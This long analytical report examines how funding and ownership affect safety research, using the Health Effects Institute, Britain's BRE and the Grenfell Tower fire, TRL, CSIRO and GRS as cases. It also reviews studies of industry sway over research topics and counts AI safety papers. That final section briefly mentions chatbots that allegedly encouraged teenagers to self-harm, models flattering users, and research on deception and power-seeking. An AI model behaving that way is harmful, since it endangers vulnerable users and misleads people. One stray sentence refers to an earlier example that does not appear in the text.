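GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), the first outside review of HEI, found that EPA and 24 manufacturers were funding 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million. GAO judged the research high quality and saw no reason to stop the funding. But HEI had completed only four projects, and GAO relied partly on the opinions of EPA and industry officials. Those opinions matter more here than usual because HEI's founders wanted evidence that both sides would accept.

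HEI faced a harder test in the late 1990s, when Congress, EPA and the industry called for it to re-analyse the data from two studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years, and an American Cancer Society study had followed more than half a million for about seven. EPA based its 1997 air standards on them, and lawmakers and industry groups questioned their reliability.

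HEI's board appointed an expert panel to oversee the work, and a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa carried it out in two stages. In the first, the team checked the data against original records and repeated the original calculations. The Six Cities study had found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after adjusting for differences such as smoking, and the team got 28 per cent. For the Cancer Society study, the original figure was 17 per cent and the team's was 18 per cent.

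The second stage tested whether other statistical models or explanations would make the link disappear. The link mostly held up, although it was weaker when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide and stronger among people with less education. A re-analysis cannot correct faults in how the original researchers collected their data, but this one did answer the charge that they had miscalculated or hidden something. The result was unwelcome to the industry groups that had doubted the studies, and HEI published it in 2000 while car makers were paying half of its core budget.

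HEI's later work on low levels of pollution also carried a risk for the industry, since evidence of harm below the legal limit is an argument for lowering the limit. HEI chose three teams by competition to study 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The teams finished in 2022 and found links between low levels of pollution and ill health, but the size and shape of the relationship varied within and between the studies. The shape matters to regulators because it shows whether each further cut in pollution brings the same benefit or a smaller one. In 2024 HEI asked for new studies of particle levels near or below current standards.

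EPA can also receive unwelcome results. HEI funds "accountability studies", which examine whether a rule or other measure improved air quality and health. According to HEI, researchers led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University found that short-term local measures against traffic congestion had done little to prevent harm to newborn babies, while long-term national limits on exhaust had probably helped.

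These cases are good evidence that the firewall works when the sponsors disagree. A study that threatens car makers may be useful to the EPA, and one that casts doubt on a regulation may be useful to car makers, so at least one sponsor has a reason to keep paying. The cases don't show what would happen to research that neither sponsor wanted.

### Critics who found it too distant

The best-documented criticism of HEI is that it was too distant from its sponsors. In 1986 EPA rated at least 44 per cent of HEI's research as highly relevant to current regulation and policy, so more than half may have been less useful to the agency. GAO wanted a more open dialogue between HEI and EPA. Guston and colleagues report that the National Academy of Sciences also found, in 1993, that the research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The Academy recommended a strategic plan, better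 relations with the sponsors, a wider range of funders and less insistence on equal contributions.

HEI responded by enlarging its board, looking beyond vehicles to other sources of pollution, and re-analysing important studies by other researchers. It also became quicker. In May 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, HEI asked for proposals to study how air pollution affected the disease. EPA's most recent scientific assessments of four major pollutants cite 38 HEI reports, which suggests that HEI's work is now relevant enough for regulators.

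The Academy's advice also had a drawback. Timely research answers questions that officials are already asking, and sponsors who work more closely with an institute have more chances to tell it what those questions are. An institute that took this advice too far could keep its firewall and still stop looking for hazards that officials have not yet noticed.

Few accounts of HEI come from complete outsiders. Terry Keating, who wrote the account in Guston and colleagues, worked at EPA, and Powers co-wrote the report. The two reviews covered the quality and usefulness of the research, so they do not settle whether the sponsors' preferences have kept some topics off the list.

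### Topics and time limits

HEI's sponsors renew their support every five years, based on the new plan. Their funding is also tied to particular subjects. EPA and the vehicle industry fund the core programme on environment and health. EPA, oil and gas companies and private foundations fund research on energy production. Philanthropies and development agencies pay for most of the work in poorer countries. The research and oversight committees set the final priorities for each programme, but they cannot spend its money on unrelated subjects.

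Between April 2020 and March 2025 HEI started 37 studies in its core programme:

- 11 on transport and urban health;
- 8 accountability studies;
- 7 on the health of particular communities;
- 5 on Covid-19;
- 3 on the combined effects of several pollutants;
- 2 on wildfires;
- 1 on biological mechanisms.

Most of these subjects bear on decisions that regulators or companies already face. Just one study examines biological mechanisms, but that is only a rough sign that HEI focuses on short-term questions, since it published three earlier studies on mechanisms in the same period and other agencies fund much more of this research.

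HEI has also found it hard to study the long-term effects of regulation. Most accountability studies have looked at short, local measures, where the improvement in air quality or the number of people affected is often too small to show a clear effect. Few have examined large programmes that ran for many years, because researchers then have to separate the effect of one rule from the effects of other rules and from general trends in health.

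An institute with five-year funding cannot promise to follow the same people for twenty years. HEI instead pays for new analyses of data that others have collected, as it did with the Six Cities study. This allows it to study decades of exposure in a few years, but only if someone else began collecting the data long ago. The firewall protects research that sponsors may not welcome, but long-term research also needs a funder who will keep paying for data collection before anyone knows what the data will show.

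HEI's founding agreement also had no provision for budget increases, so the total stayed close to $6 million a year for about two decades while prices rose.

Guston and colleagues argue that an institute like HEI is stable because it answers to two sides with opposing interests. They compare it with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology and had a governing board of Democrats and Republicans. Both parties regarded the office as neutral, but Congress closed it in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending. A reputation for neutrality helps an institute answer charges of bias, but gives it less protection from a funder who wants to save money.

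### EPA's money since 2025

Federal money spent by HEI fell sharply before the current grant began. ProcurementExpress' *Health Effects Institute* gives the figures for 2022 to 2024, and its *Audit 379806* gives the last figure. Both reproduce federal audit records.

| Year to June | Federal money HEI spent |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.74 million |
| 2023 | $6.00 million |
| 2024 | $4.30 million |
| 2025 | $1.90 million |

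EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* grant was ending, which may explain the fall. The money in the last year came from EPA's Office of Research and Development, which EPA then moved to eliminate. NEHA (2026), an association of environmental health professionals, argued that EPA could not meet its legal duties without the office's fundamental, long-term research.

EPA has continued to fund HEI, awarding it $15 million in September 2025 for the five years to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records. That is much less than the $25 million over five years reported in EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). The new award comes to $3 million a year, the same as EPA contributed in HEI's early days, but after inflation that buys roughly a quarter of what it did in 1980.

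The new money comes from EPA's air office, which writes the pollution rules. This may make HEI's research more useful to the officials who need it, but it also ties the funding more closely to their aims. The award record links the grant to three general agency goals: clean air and water, American "energy dominance" and American car jobs. These are labels that EPA attaches to its spending. After the change of office, the grant's description still leaves the choice of studies to HEI's committees and board, so the firewall remains in place, at least on paper.

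HEI was already spending more than it received. According to 990Finder's *Health Effects Institute*, it took in $13.25 million in the year to June 2025 and spent $15.74 million, leaving net assets of $5.88 million. Those assets could cover losses of this size for a little over two more years. ProPublica's *Health Effects Institute* shows a loss of about $2.2 million the year before. HEI lost money partly because it kept funding researchers. The grants it paid out rose from $4.8 million to $5.7 million in a year, according to OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Health Effects Institute* (2026). HEI's *HEI Sponsors* now states that it "typically" receives balanced funding from EPA and the vehicle industry.

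HEI's research programme has changed less than its budget. The plan for 2025 to 2030 gives priority to the health effects of replacing old vehicles with cleaner ones. It also takes a modest step towards longer-range work by creating a committee to watch for new technologies and fuels that could change what people breathe. The energy programme is expanding beyond oil and gas, and HEI expects to study people's exposures near data centres. EPA's grant is based on one call for proposals a year and 20 to 40 studies in total, similar to the 37 in the previous five years.

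The first call under the new plan was smaller than that. The Health Effects Institute's *Advancing Satellite-Derived Air Quality Data and Approaches for Use in Health Studies* offered $1 million for two or three studies of one to two years each, and required them to focus on air quality in the United States. HEI published the call months before EPA made its award, so HEI cannot have been following EPA's new goals, though it may have been trying to anticipate them. In November 2026 HEI was still recruiting staff and inviting applications for a three-year research award, according to its *Announcements* (2026).

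How EPA uses HEI's evidence may matter more than how much it grants HEI. In *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, Feldscher reported in January 2026 that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. Studies of how many people a limit protects are less useful to an agency that no longer counts the savings. Congress has protected EPA's overall budget so far, but that does not ensure that the agency will use the research. It gave EPA $8.82 billion for 2026 when the president had asked for $4.16 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations*.

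HEI's design relies on two sponsors with opposing interests. If EPA and the car makers both came to prefer weaker pollution limits, neither would have much reason to pay for further research on harm at low levels. HEI's committees could still choose such studies while the present grant lasts, but the sponsors will decide in 2030 whether to fund another plan that includes these studies.

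## When a safety laboratory is sold or must earn its income

Researchers can compare a laboratory before and after a government sells it or orders it to earn more of its income. They can't do this with the Health Effects Institute, which has had the same two kinds of sponsor since 1980. The before-and-after comparison is rough because governments tend to make these changes while also cutting budgets and rewriting regulations.

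The best-documented case is the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British fire and building safety laboratory that the government privatised in 1997. We know far more about it than about most commercial laboratories because the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire obtained its records and questioned its staff. The fire spread up the new cladding of the London block of flats in June 2017 and killed 72 people.

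### A laboratory owned by a charity

British government scientists began to study construction in the 1920s and fire in the late 1940s, and in 1972 the government combined this work in the Building Research Establishment (BRE). BRE supplied much of the technical basis for the Building Regulations, the legal minimum standards for construction. In 1990 it became an agency inside the Department of the Environment, with its own financial targets. One target set the share of its income that should come from outside the government, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In its last year as an agency, BRE aimed for only 9 per cent and reached 8.87 per cent, according to its final public accounts (Building Research Establishment, 2005).

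Robert Jones, the construction minister, wanted the sale to secure impartial research at good value and to make BRE responsive to the industry's commercial needs (Hansard, 1997). He saw no conflict between these aims because he thought the new ownership would protect BRE's impartiality. He sold BRE to a team of its own managers, who beat a bid from University College London (Wolmar, *Row builds up over the latest privatisation*). The government eventually received £6.8 million. It also planned to give BRE some new contracts without competition (Hansard, 1997). The managers expected to cut about 115 of the 660 staff.

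The managers' bid put BRE under a non-profit body, the Foundation for the Built Environment, now the BRE Trust. The Foundation receives any profits, and its members were grouped into seven "colleges", each for one interest group, such as materials suppliers (Glass & Glazing's *Bre Privatised*). In February 1997 its only members were two employees of the bid team's law firm, according to Hansard (1997), so the structure Jones was judging was still mostly a plan. Today the trust is a charity and appoints most of the directors of BRE's parent company (BRE Trust, 2025).

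No manufacturer therefore owns BRE, and no shareholder has a private owner's usual incentive to cut corners for profit. But BRE still has to pay its staff, and its sources of income have changed. The table combines its last public accounts with the Charity Commission's *Financial history BRE TRUST*.

| Year to March | Total income | From the UK government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 (as an agency) | £37.1 million | £33.0 million | 89% |
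| 2021 | £52.3 million | £13.9 million | 27% |
| 2025 | £64.8 million | £5.0 million | 8% |

After inflation, BRE's government money has fallen by about nine-tenths since the sale. The newer figures cover the whole group, which also certifies products and rates buildings' environmental performance, so they don't show how much income comes from testing for manufacturers. They also don't show what BRE spends on safety research.

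### Mistakes made before the sale

In April 1991 a fire climbed the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block in Merseyside. Its plastic cladding panels had a Class 0 rating, which was based on small-scale surface tests, so a panel could pass even if the material inside would burn. BRE, which the government still owned, investigated the fire. Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024), who ran the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, found that BRE's report never mentioned that the panels were combustible. Its investigators had apparently taken Class 0 to mean that the panels were not combustible.

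The department was paying for similar cladding on other blocks, and its press office asked officials to play down the fire. There is no evidence that this affected BRE's report.

Three years later, BRE scientist Raymond Connolly built ten full-scale cladding systems, eight of them with Class 0 plastic panels, and set fire to them. Flames spread extensively in nearly all of those eight, and he correctly concluded that small-scale tests did not reflect the danger. The department left Class 0 in its guidance to builders, Approved Document B. Connolly himself saw no need for urgent action or for a rule that tall buildings should have only non-combustible walls.

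The laboratory made an elementary error, and its owner then ignored its good research, though neither case involved a commercial client. Moore-Bick and colleagues blame the government for failures throughout 1991 to 2017.

### Research for the government after 1997

In 1999 one person died in a cladding fire at Garnock Court, a block of flats in Scotland. BRE investigated for the local council and tested the panels, which burned so fiercely that they endangered the test equipment. BRE told the council that the panels had very probably never met Class 0. Its August 2000 report to the government repeated much of the same text but left out that finding. The inquiry thought the omission was probably deliberate, but could not establish who was responsible or why.

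In response to the fire, a parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. Nick Raynsford, who in opposition had accused ministers of rushing the sale of BRE, was now the construction minister. On his officials' advice, he kept Class 0 and made the full-scale test an alternative to it.

The government then paid BRE for a series of experiments. In 2001 BRE tested a wall of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later used on Grenfell Tower. The wall exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff stopped the test. BRE also found that only four of 11 products sold as Class 0 met the standard.

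Two of BRE's senior scientists, Debbie Smith and Sarah Colwell, told the inquiry that after the test they knew these panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. BRE's report noted only that the panel had met Class 0 but performed badly in other tests, and that the matter might need further consideration. The scientists believed that they should present the data and leave the department to interpret them. Nobody told the manufacturers of the seven failed products, and the results stayed unpublished until after the Grenfell fire.

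A client can buy accurate data without learning what the people who produced it think. The department had no fire-science advisers of its own, so it relied on BRE for warnings that BRE was not contracted to give.

### Fifteen minutes for each fire

BRE's longest-running safety contract, the Investigation of Real Fires, began in 1988 and studied actual fires to find out whether the regulations worked. It was potentially BRE's most useful long-term safety research, because it could have revealed a hazard that took decades to become obvious.

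BRE's budget for investigating fires stayed at about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, while prices rose by about 30 per cent. BRE wrote between 200 and 500 short reports a year, mostly from news stories, and had about 15 minutes for each fire. When cladding burned at Sudbury House in London in 2010, BRE did not investigate on site and missed a video, posted online that day, of flames climbing the building. From 2012 its contract allowed at most eight site visits a year.

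The project was also badly designed for rare disasters. BRE and the department looked for frequent problems rather than severe ones, so a single severe fire did not count as a pattern. The project ran for almost 30 years, but each contract lasted only two or three. David Crowder, who later ran the project, worried about burning debris that carried fire downwards, and BRE reported several such incidents between 2007 and 2016. But no single report included enough of them to show a trend, and little effort went into looking across reports.

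In its final research reports from 2001 to 2015, BRE told the department that its findings had "reaffirmed the overall effectiveness" of the regulations. It repeated this in 2005 after a fire in Salford that led the department to amend its guidance.

The department also limited what BRE could contribute. In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people. Within four weeks, before BRE's investigators had worked out how the fire had spread, an official told BRE that it need not visit the site again. Crowder was disappointed, but BRE never objected in writing. In 2012, when ministers wanted fewer regulations, the department told BRE not to volunteer policy recommendations. Moore-Bick and colleagues conclude that BRE kept quiet because it knew the government did not want such advice.

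### Tests that manufacturers paid for

Since 2002 Britain has had a standard large-scale cladding test, BS 8414, which BRE developed. The laboratory builds a section of wall several storeys high, lights a fire at its base and measures how far the heat spreads. For many years BRE was the only British organisation that could run the test, which should have made it easier for BRE to be strict, because a manufacturer that disliked its standards had nowhere else in the country to go.

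The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment (BRE) did not properly record the materials that arrived for a fire test or check that the finished wall matched the drawings. BRE maintained that the design of the wall was entirely the client's business. The inquiry accepted this but saw no reason why BRE could not have checked that its report described the wall it had tested.

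Its findings on two insulation makers are more serious:

- **Kingspan.** In 2004 Colwell gave the company what amounted to advice on how to pass. After a disastrous test in 2007, BRE staff told Kingspan privately that its insulation had gone on burning after the flame source was out. At the company's request, BRE wrote in its report only that the system as a whole had failed.
- **Celotex.** After a failed test in February 2014, Phil Clark, who managed BRE's burn hall, advised the company on improving its system. The second test, in May, included magnesium oxide boards that the test report did not mention. The inquiry found that Clark knew about the boards. He denied having given advice.

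Celotex later supplied most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. The inquiry blamed BRE's management for never training Clark in impartiality. It also criticised Smith for seeing a 2014 industry meeting on cladding fires as a threat to BRE's position and putting that concern ahead of public safety.

Outside oversight of BRE was also weak. UKAS, the national body that accredits laboratories, watched only one of these cladding tests between 2008 and 2016. In 2021 one of its assessors wrote a critical report. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without telling the assessor, then withdrew that version as well. The same assessor returned that summer and made many adverse findings.

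Shleifer's case for private ownership is most convincing for standard tests. But this standard described how to run the fire test and left the laboratory to decide how closely to check what the client had delivered. The people at risk from a poor check were future residents, who had no part in the contract.

### How much the sale explains

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry says that BRE's relationship with the department became "less beneficial" once BRE had to work commercially, because BRE had changed from an adviser into a contractor that felt no duty to give independent advice. It does not say that keeping BRE public would have prevented the fire. The department had the evidence against Class 0 by 1994 but kept the classification until after 2017, and deregulation would have put pressure on a government laboratory as well.

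The sale probably matters most for the tests. BRE already did some work for outside clients in 1997, but it depended on them far less than it did later. The inquiry also criticised two other bodies that certified the same products. It found that the British Board of Agrément was too eager to please its customers, and that Local Authority Building Control (LABC) accepted manufacturers' wording uncritically. LABC represents council inspectors, so it had not been privatised as BRE had. Dependence on manufacturers' fees therefore seems to be a better explanation of these failings than private ownership, and it would also explain why ownership by a charity gave so little protection.

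BRE welcomed the final report, promised to review it and offered to work with the government on a new testing regime. It had already sent the inquiry a paper on how it had improved its practices.

Before the report appeared, the government had already banned the type of panel used on Grenfell Tower from buildings of any height and restricted other combustible materials in the walls of tall ones. The inquiry made 58 recommendations, according to Pinsent Masons, including a single construction regulator. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* (2024) interpreted the plan as a move to state certification of products. In February 2025 the government accepted all the recommendations, nine of them only in principle. It agreed to create the regulator but not to let it test or certify products, because the regulator would then have to police its own work.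 It published its plans for the regulator in December 2025, and in January 2026 it moved the existing Building Safety Regulator into a new body as a first step. Under this approach, manufacturers would still pay for tests, but the laboratories would be supervised more closely.

### The Transport Research Laboratory

In 1996 the government sold the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), which had studied British roads since 1933, in a similar way to BRE. The buyer was the Transport Research Foundation, a non-profit company whose members come from the transport sector. TRL had to compete for more of its work and sought more private and foreign clients. But the transport department and the agency responsible for England's main roads remained major customers, so TRL's mix of clients changed less than BRE's.

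In 1997, soon after it was sold, TRL ran the first crash tests for what became Euro NCAP, the programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars. Manufacturers complained that the ratings were too harsh. The transport department had supported the project since before the sale, and the project's organisers intended the results for car buyers, so a manufacturer could not ask TRL to keep a bad result vague.

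As well as privatising TRL, the government made heavy cuts to road building in the mid-1990s, which would have reduced demand for some of TRL's research under any owner. TRL has never faced an inquiry with the powers of the Grenfell Inquiry, so its better reputation may partly reflect less scrutiny.

### CSIRO's target for outside income

Australia's national research organisation, CSIRO, remained publicly owned, but in 1988 the government told it to earn 30 per cent of its income from outside its main grant. The target moved its work towards clients, which included other government bodies and farm research funds as well as companies. The target's effect is hard to isolate because CSIRO reorganised its divisions at about the same time and its grant was under pressure. The government dropped the uniform target in the early 2000s.

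In February 2016 Larry Marshall, a former venture capitalist who had become chief executive of CSIRO a year earlier, announced that up to 350 jobs would change. Climate research faced some of the deepest cuts. Marshall argued that scientists had already shown that the climate was changing, and that CSIRO should now work on how to respond. This was a decision against long-range safety research, because measurements of the harm from burning fossil fuels lose much of their value if they stop for a few years.

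The earnings target had been gone for more than a decade, so a cut to the grant in 2014 is a more direct cause, along with a chief executive who wanted research to lead to products. Internal emails released to a Senate committee also show managers doubting the case for public-good climate work that had no link to jobs and growth. So CSIRO could turn away from this research without being sold or having a formal earnings target.

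Public ownership made it easier to reverse part of CSIRO's decision. Thousands of scientists protested, and in April CSIRO promised a climate centre in Hobart with 40 staff and ten years of support. In August the science minister, Greg Hunt, ordered it to add 15 climate scientists and A$37 million over ten years. No minister could give BRE a similar order after Lakanal House, and the department that had paid BRE's staff for the work had itself ended it.

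### Contract income without industry clients: GRS

GRS, the German reactor safety company, has always earned its income from contracts. The federal government and a group of technical inspection bodies, mainly the TÜVs, own 46 per cent each, and the states of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia own 4 per cent each. The TÜVs inspect nuclear plants for state regulators but also do a lot of commercial testing, so one might expect them to pull GRS towards industry's interests.

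The source of GRS's contracts has worked against this, since most come from federal ministries and other public bodies that want expert advice or research on nuclear safety. Like Fraunhofer, GRS has to win projects, but it doesn't get Fraunhofer's financial reward for industry income. Its German risk studies of 1979 and 1989 estimated how often a reactor accident might happen and what the consequences would be, which reactor operators had reasons both to pay for and to avoid.

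GRS's work changed because demand for it changed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Germany created an environment ministry that took charge of reactor safety, and after Fukushima in 2011 it decided to close its reactors. The last three shut in April 2023. GRS has moved towards radioactive waste and the safety of reactors abroad, including those in Ukraine. Its owners did not cause this shift, and client work did not displace public-interest work, because GRS's client work is largely public-interest work. The weakness of this arrangement is that a ministry with no reactors left to regulate may lose interest in research that takes twenty years, even though reactors in neighbouring countries will still be running.

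## What counts of studies show about sponsors and topics

BRE and TRL had similar owners after their sale but handled unwelcome test results very differently, so a few cases cannot show how industry money usually affects research. Some researchers have instead compared large numbers of projects or papers to see whether particular topics are more common under particular sponsors. These comparisons can show a general pattern, but rarely how anyone reached a decision.

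### What companies pay researchers to study

In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues published a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a question without combining it into a single estimate. They searched three research databases up to September 2017, checked reference lists and asked experts for more studies. They included empirical studies and systematic reviews, in any field, of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions, and excluded studies that looked only at methods, results or conclusions. Thirty-six articles met these criteria.

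| Method | Articles | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the topics of research with different sponsors | 19 | Companies tend to favour topics that lead to something they can sell |
| Reading companies' internal documents | 7 | Companies promoted research that supported their policy and legal positions |
| Surveying or interviewing researchers | 10 | Researchers generally knew that sponsors could influence their priorities |

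The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives examples of the first finding. Medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot of money. Food companies typically fund studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, which lets them advertise manufactured products that contain those nutrients.

The board in the earlier example did this when it put the better tool first. The 19 comparisons covered different industries and sorted topics differently, so the review shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

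A food company can pay for a lot of health research while funding little on its own products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40 per cent of the projects funded by Coca-Cola and the Mars chocolate company's cocoa research centre dealt with lack of physical activity, and 10 per cent with highly processed foods. Research on exercise is real health research, and a count of obesity studies would include it alongside research on sugary drinks. These were the only two funders that had disclosed enough detail to analyse, and companies that disclosed nothing may have behaved better or worse.

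The seven studies of internal company documents are the best evidence of intent. Tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies tried to protect themselves from lawsuits by promoting some research questions over others, and spread these questions through conferences, committees and joint initiatives with people outside industry. A mixed research institute could serve the same purpose. But internal documents often become public through lawsuits or leaks, so they probably over-represent the companies with the most to hide.

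Evidence from researchers' own accounts is weaker. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied research with commercial uses, but they also tended to be more comfortable with industry's influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (2021) notes that studies of collaboration between universities and companies disagree about whether it skews academic research. The studies relied on interviews, surveys and single cases, and researchers may not notice what influences their choices. They also looked only for direct links such as contracts, but a scientist who takes no company money may still move to a subject that company money has made fashionable.

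Bero later stated the scoping review's conclusion more strongly, telling a workshop that sponsors' agendas rarely align with public health (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023). The review's 36 articles better support the milder claim that companies tend to favour marketable topics.

### Sponsors' influence on results

A different and larger body of research is about whether sponsors influence what studies find. The standard review is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh, Bero and others updated in 2017. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored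 studies to do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

Poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were as good as the others on most of the usual checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. So the bias probably has another source, and the choice of question is a likely one. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Without a comparison to a rival company's drug, even a faultless trial can make the sponsor's drug look good.

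The review has much less evidence on harm. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable results on side effects. Sponsored studies did so an estimated 1.37 times as often, but the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might do so about a third less often than independent studies or nearly three times as often.

Shared funding may reduce bias in results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. The other funders may have insisted on fairer comparisons, but companies may also pay the whole cost of trials they expect to succeed. Both percentages are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because doctors tend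 to cite successful treatments more.

### Company directors on university boards

A few studies have looked at boards instead of sponsors. Many trustees on the boards of American universities are also directors of large companies. The higher education researcher Sheila Slaughter and her colleagues have spent years tracing these links, mostly at members of the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities.

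In *University trustees as channels between academe and industry*, Slaughter and Mathies compared the 1997 and 2005 trustees of the 26 private universities in the Association of American Universities. The number of trustees stayed the same, but about a third fewer had ties to companies. The percentage with ties to science-based companies did not change. Over the same period, each university's research fields became more similar to those of its trustees' companies. Universities with more trustees from science-based companies also received more research money.

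This is what we would expect if trustees steered research towards their companies' interests, but other explanations fit as well. A university building up its biology department has good reason to recruit a drug company executive as a trustee. According to the University at Buffalo, Slaughter herself asked whether pharmaceutical executives become trustees because they are interested in knowledge, or whether universities choose them because their companies can fund and sell what the faculty discovers.

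In *Institutional Conflict of Interest* (2014), Slaughter, Thomas and colleagues studied the same 26 universities at three points between 1994 and 2005. They grouped universities and companies with similar patents, then measured how many directors these institutions shared within and between groups. They reasoned that closer ties within a group suggested a greater potential for conflicts of interest. This method can identify universities whose trustees may have a commercial stake in the university's research, but not whether the trustees acted on it.

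Taylor, Barringer and Slaughter (2022), in *University Board Connectivity, Finances, and Research Production, 1985–2015*, used a stronger method on 54 boards, with data from every tenth year. In simplified form, their model is

outcome = constant for the board + β × number of outside ties + effects of other characteristics.

The constant absorbs everything about a university that stays the same, such as its location or long-standing wealth. The estimate of β therefore comes from comparing each university with itself at other dates. When a board had more ties to outside organisations, its university published more papers, and a larger share of them were in biology. Other outcomes, such as endowment growth, showed no such link.

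Biology could have grown for other reasons that the model did not account for. A new medical school, for example, might attract both biologists and well-connected trustees. The 54 boards and four dates gave at most 216 observations, which is not many for separating such causes. Taylor and colleagues say it is unclear whether trustees coordinate research directly, make it easier indirectly or were given their seats because of their connections.

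A study of public and private universities found that ties to outside organisations grew, especially to finance, whereas Slaughter and Mathies found fewer trustees with company ties. The results are compatible because the first study counted ties to all kinds of organisation, while Slaughter and Mathies counted trustees, and only at private universities.

Trustees are also far removed from individual projects. University-industry research centres, the subject of Cohen, Florida and Randazzese's *For Knowledge and Profit* (1996), would be a better test because their advisory boards are closer to the research. The grant that funded some of Slaughter's work included a plan to study such boards. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, her team expected to find that biomedical centres' advisory boards had links to the companies that university trustees directed. If so, a company could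 influence a university through both its governing board and a research centre. But this was only a hypothesis, and it concerned connections rather than the choice of projects.

### AI companies and universities

AI companies publish research under their own names, which makes it easier to compare their choice of topics with that of universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched for safety-related words, then used an OpenAI language model to identify the papers about safety and reliability. The model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories.

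| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Measuring a model's abilities, risks and faults |
| Alignment | Making models behave as people intend, including research on deception and power-seeking |
| Post-deployment risks | Effects of products in use, such as addictiveness, persuasion and commercial misuse |
| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of particular groups |
| Agent safety | Risks from AI systems that act on their own or with each other |
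| Interpretability | Explaining how a model arrives at its output |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and disclosure |
| Privacy and security | Attacks, misuse and leaks of personal data |

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper according to each institution's share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. About 16 per cent of the companies' papers were about safety, compared with 12 per cent of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety research in general.

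Companies and universities studied different topics. Companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and testing. They published little on policy, agents or the risks of products in use, and by the end of the period only universities were paying attention to ethics and bias. Google DeepMind also did a lot of work on privacy and security, which its customers value. Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm two earlier counts, one by Delaney and colleagues and one by Toner and Acharya.

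Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, and found them in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The table shows their figures as a share of each group's total output. The last column gives the proportion of each area's papers that counted as safety research.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Safety research |
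|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 18% |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 28% |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 94% |

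The universities' lead comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. The other five areas together made up a larger share of companies' papers (2.9 per cent) than of universities' (2.2 per cent). Relative to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers as well as causing harm. Most of the medical and financial papers weren't about safety, and universities with hospitals would publish more on medicine in any case. So the gap between 4 and 6 per cent is weak evidence that companies avoid research on harm. The scarcity of such research anywhere is better evidence. None of the papers on how AI influences people's behaviour dealt with addiction or with users' emotional relationships with chatbots, although parents had already sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to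 harm themselves.

Universities may have avoided these subjects because they lacked data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outsiders usually have to work with leaked or donated conversations. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give accredited researchers access to such records, with legal protection for both sides. A company that withholds its records limits some of what universities can study, even if it neither funds nor governs them.

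The categories do not cleanly separate research before release from research after it. Each paper could go into only one category, and several studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users, were counted under alignment. A rough check by Strauss and colleagues also suggested that 15 to 35 per cent of testing papers dealt substantively with products in use, with little difference between companies and universities. The counts therefore understate research on harms in use, though probably not by enough to change the main result.

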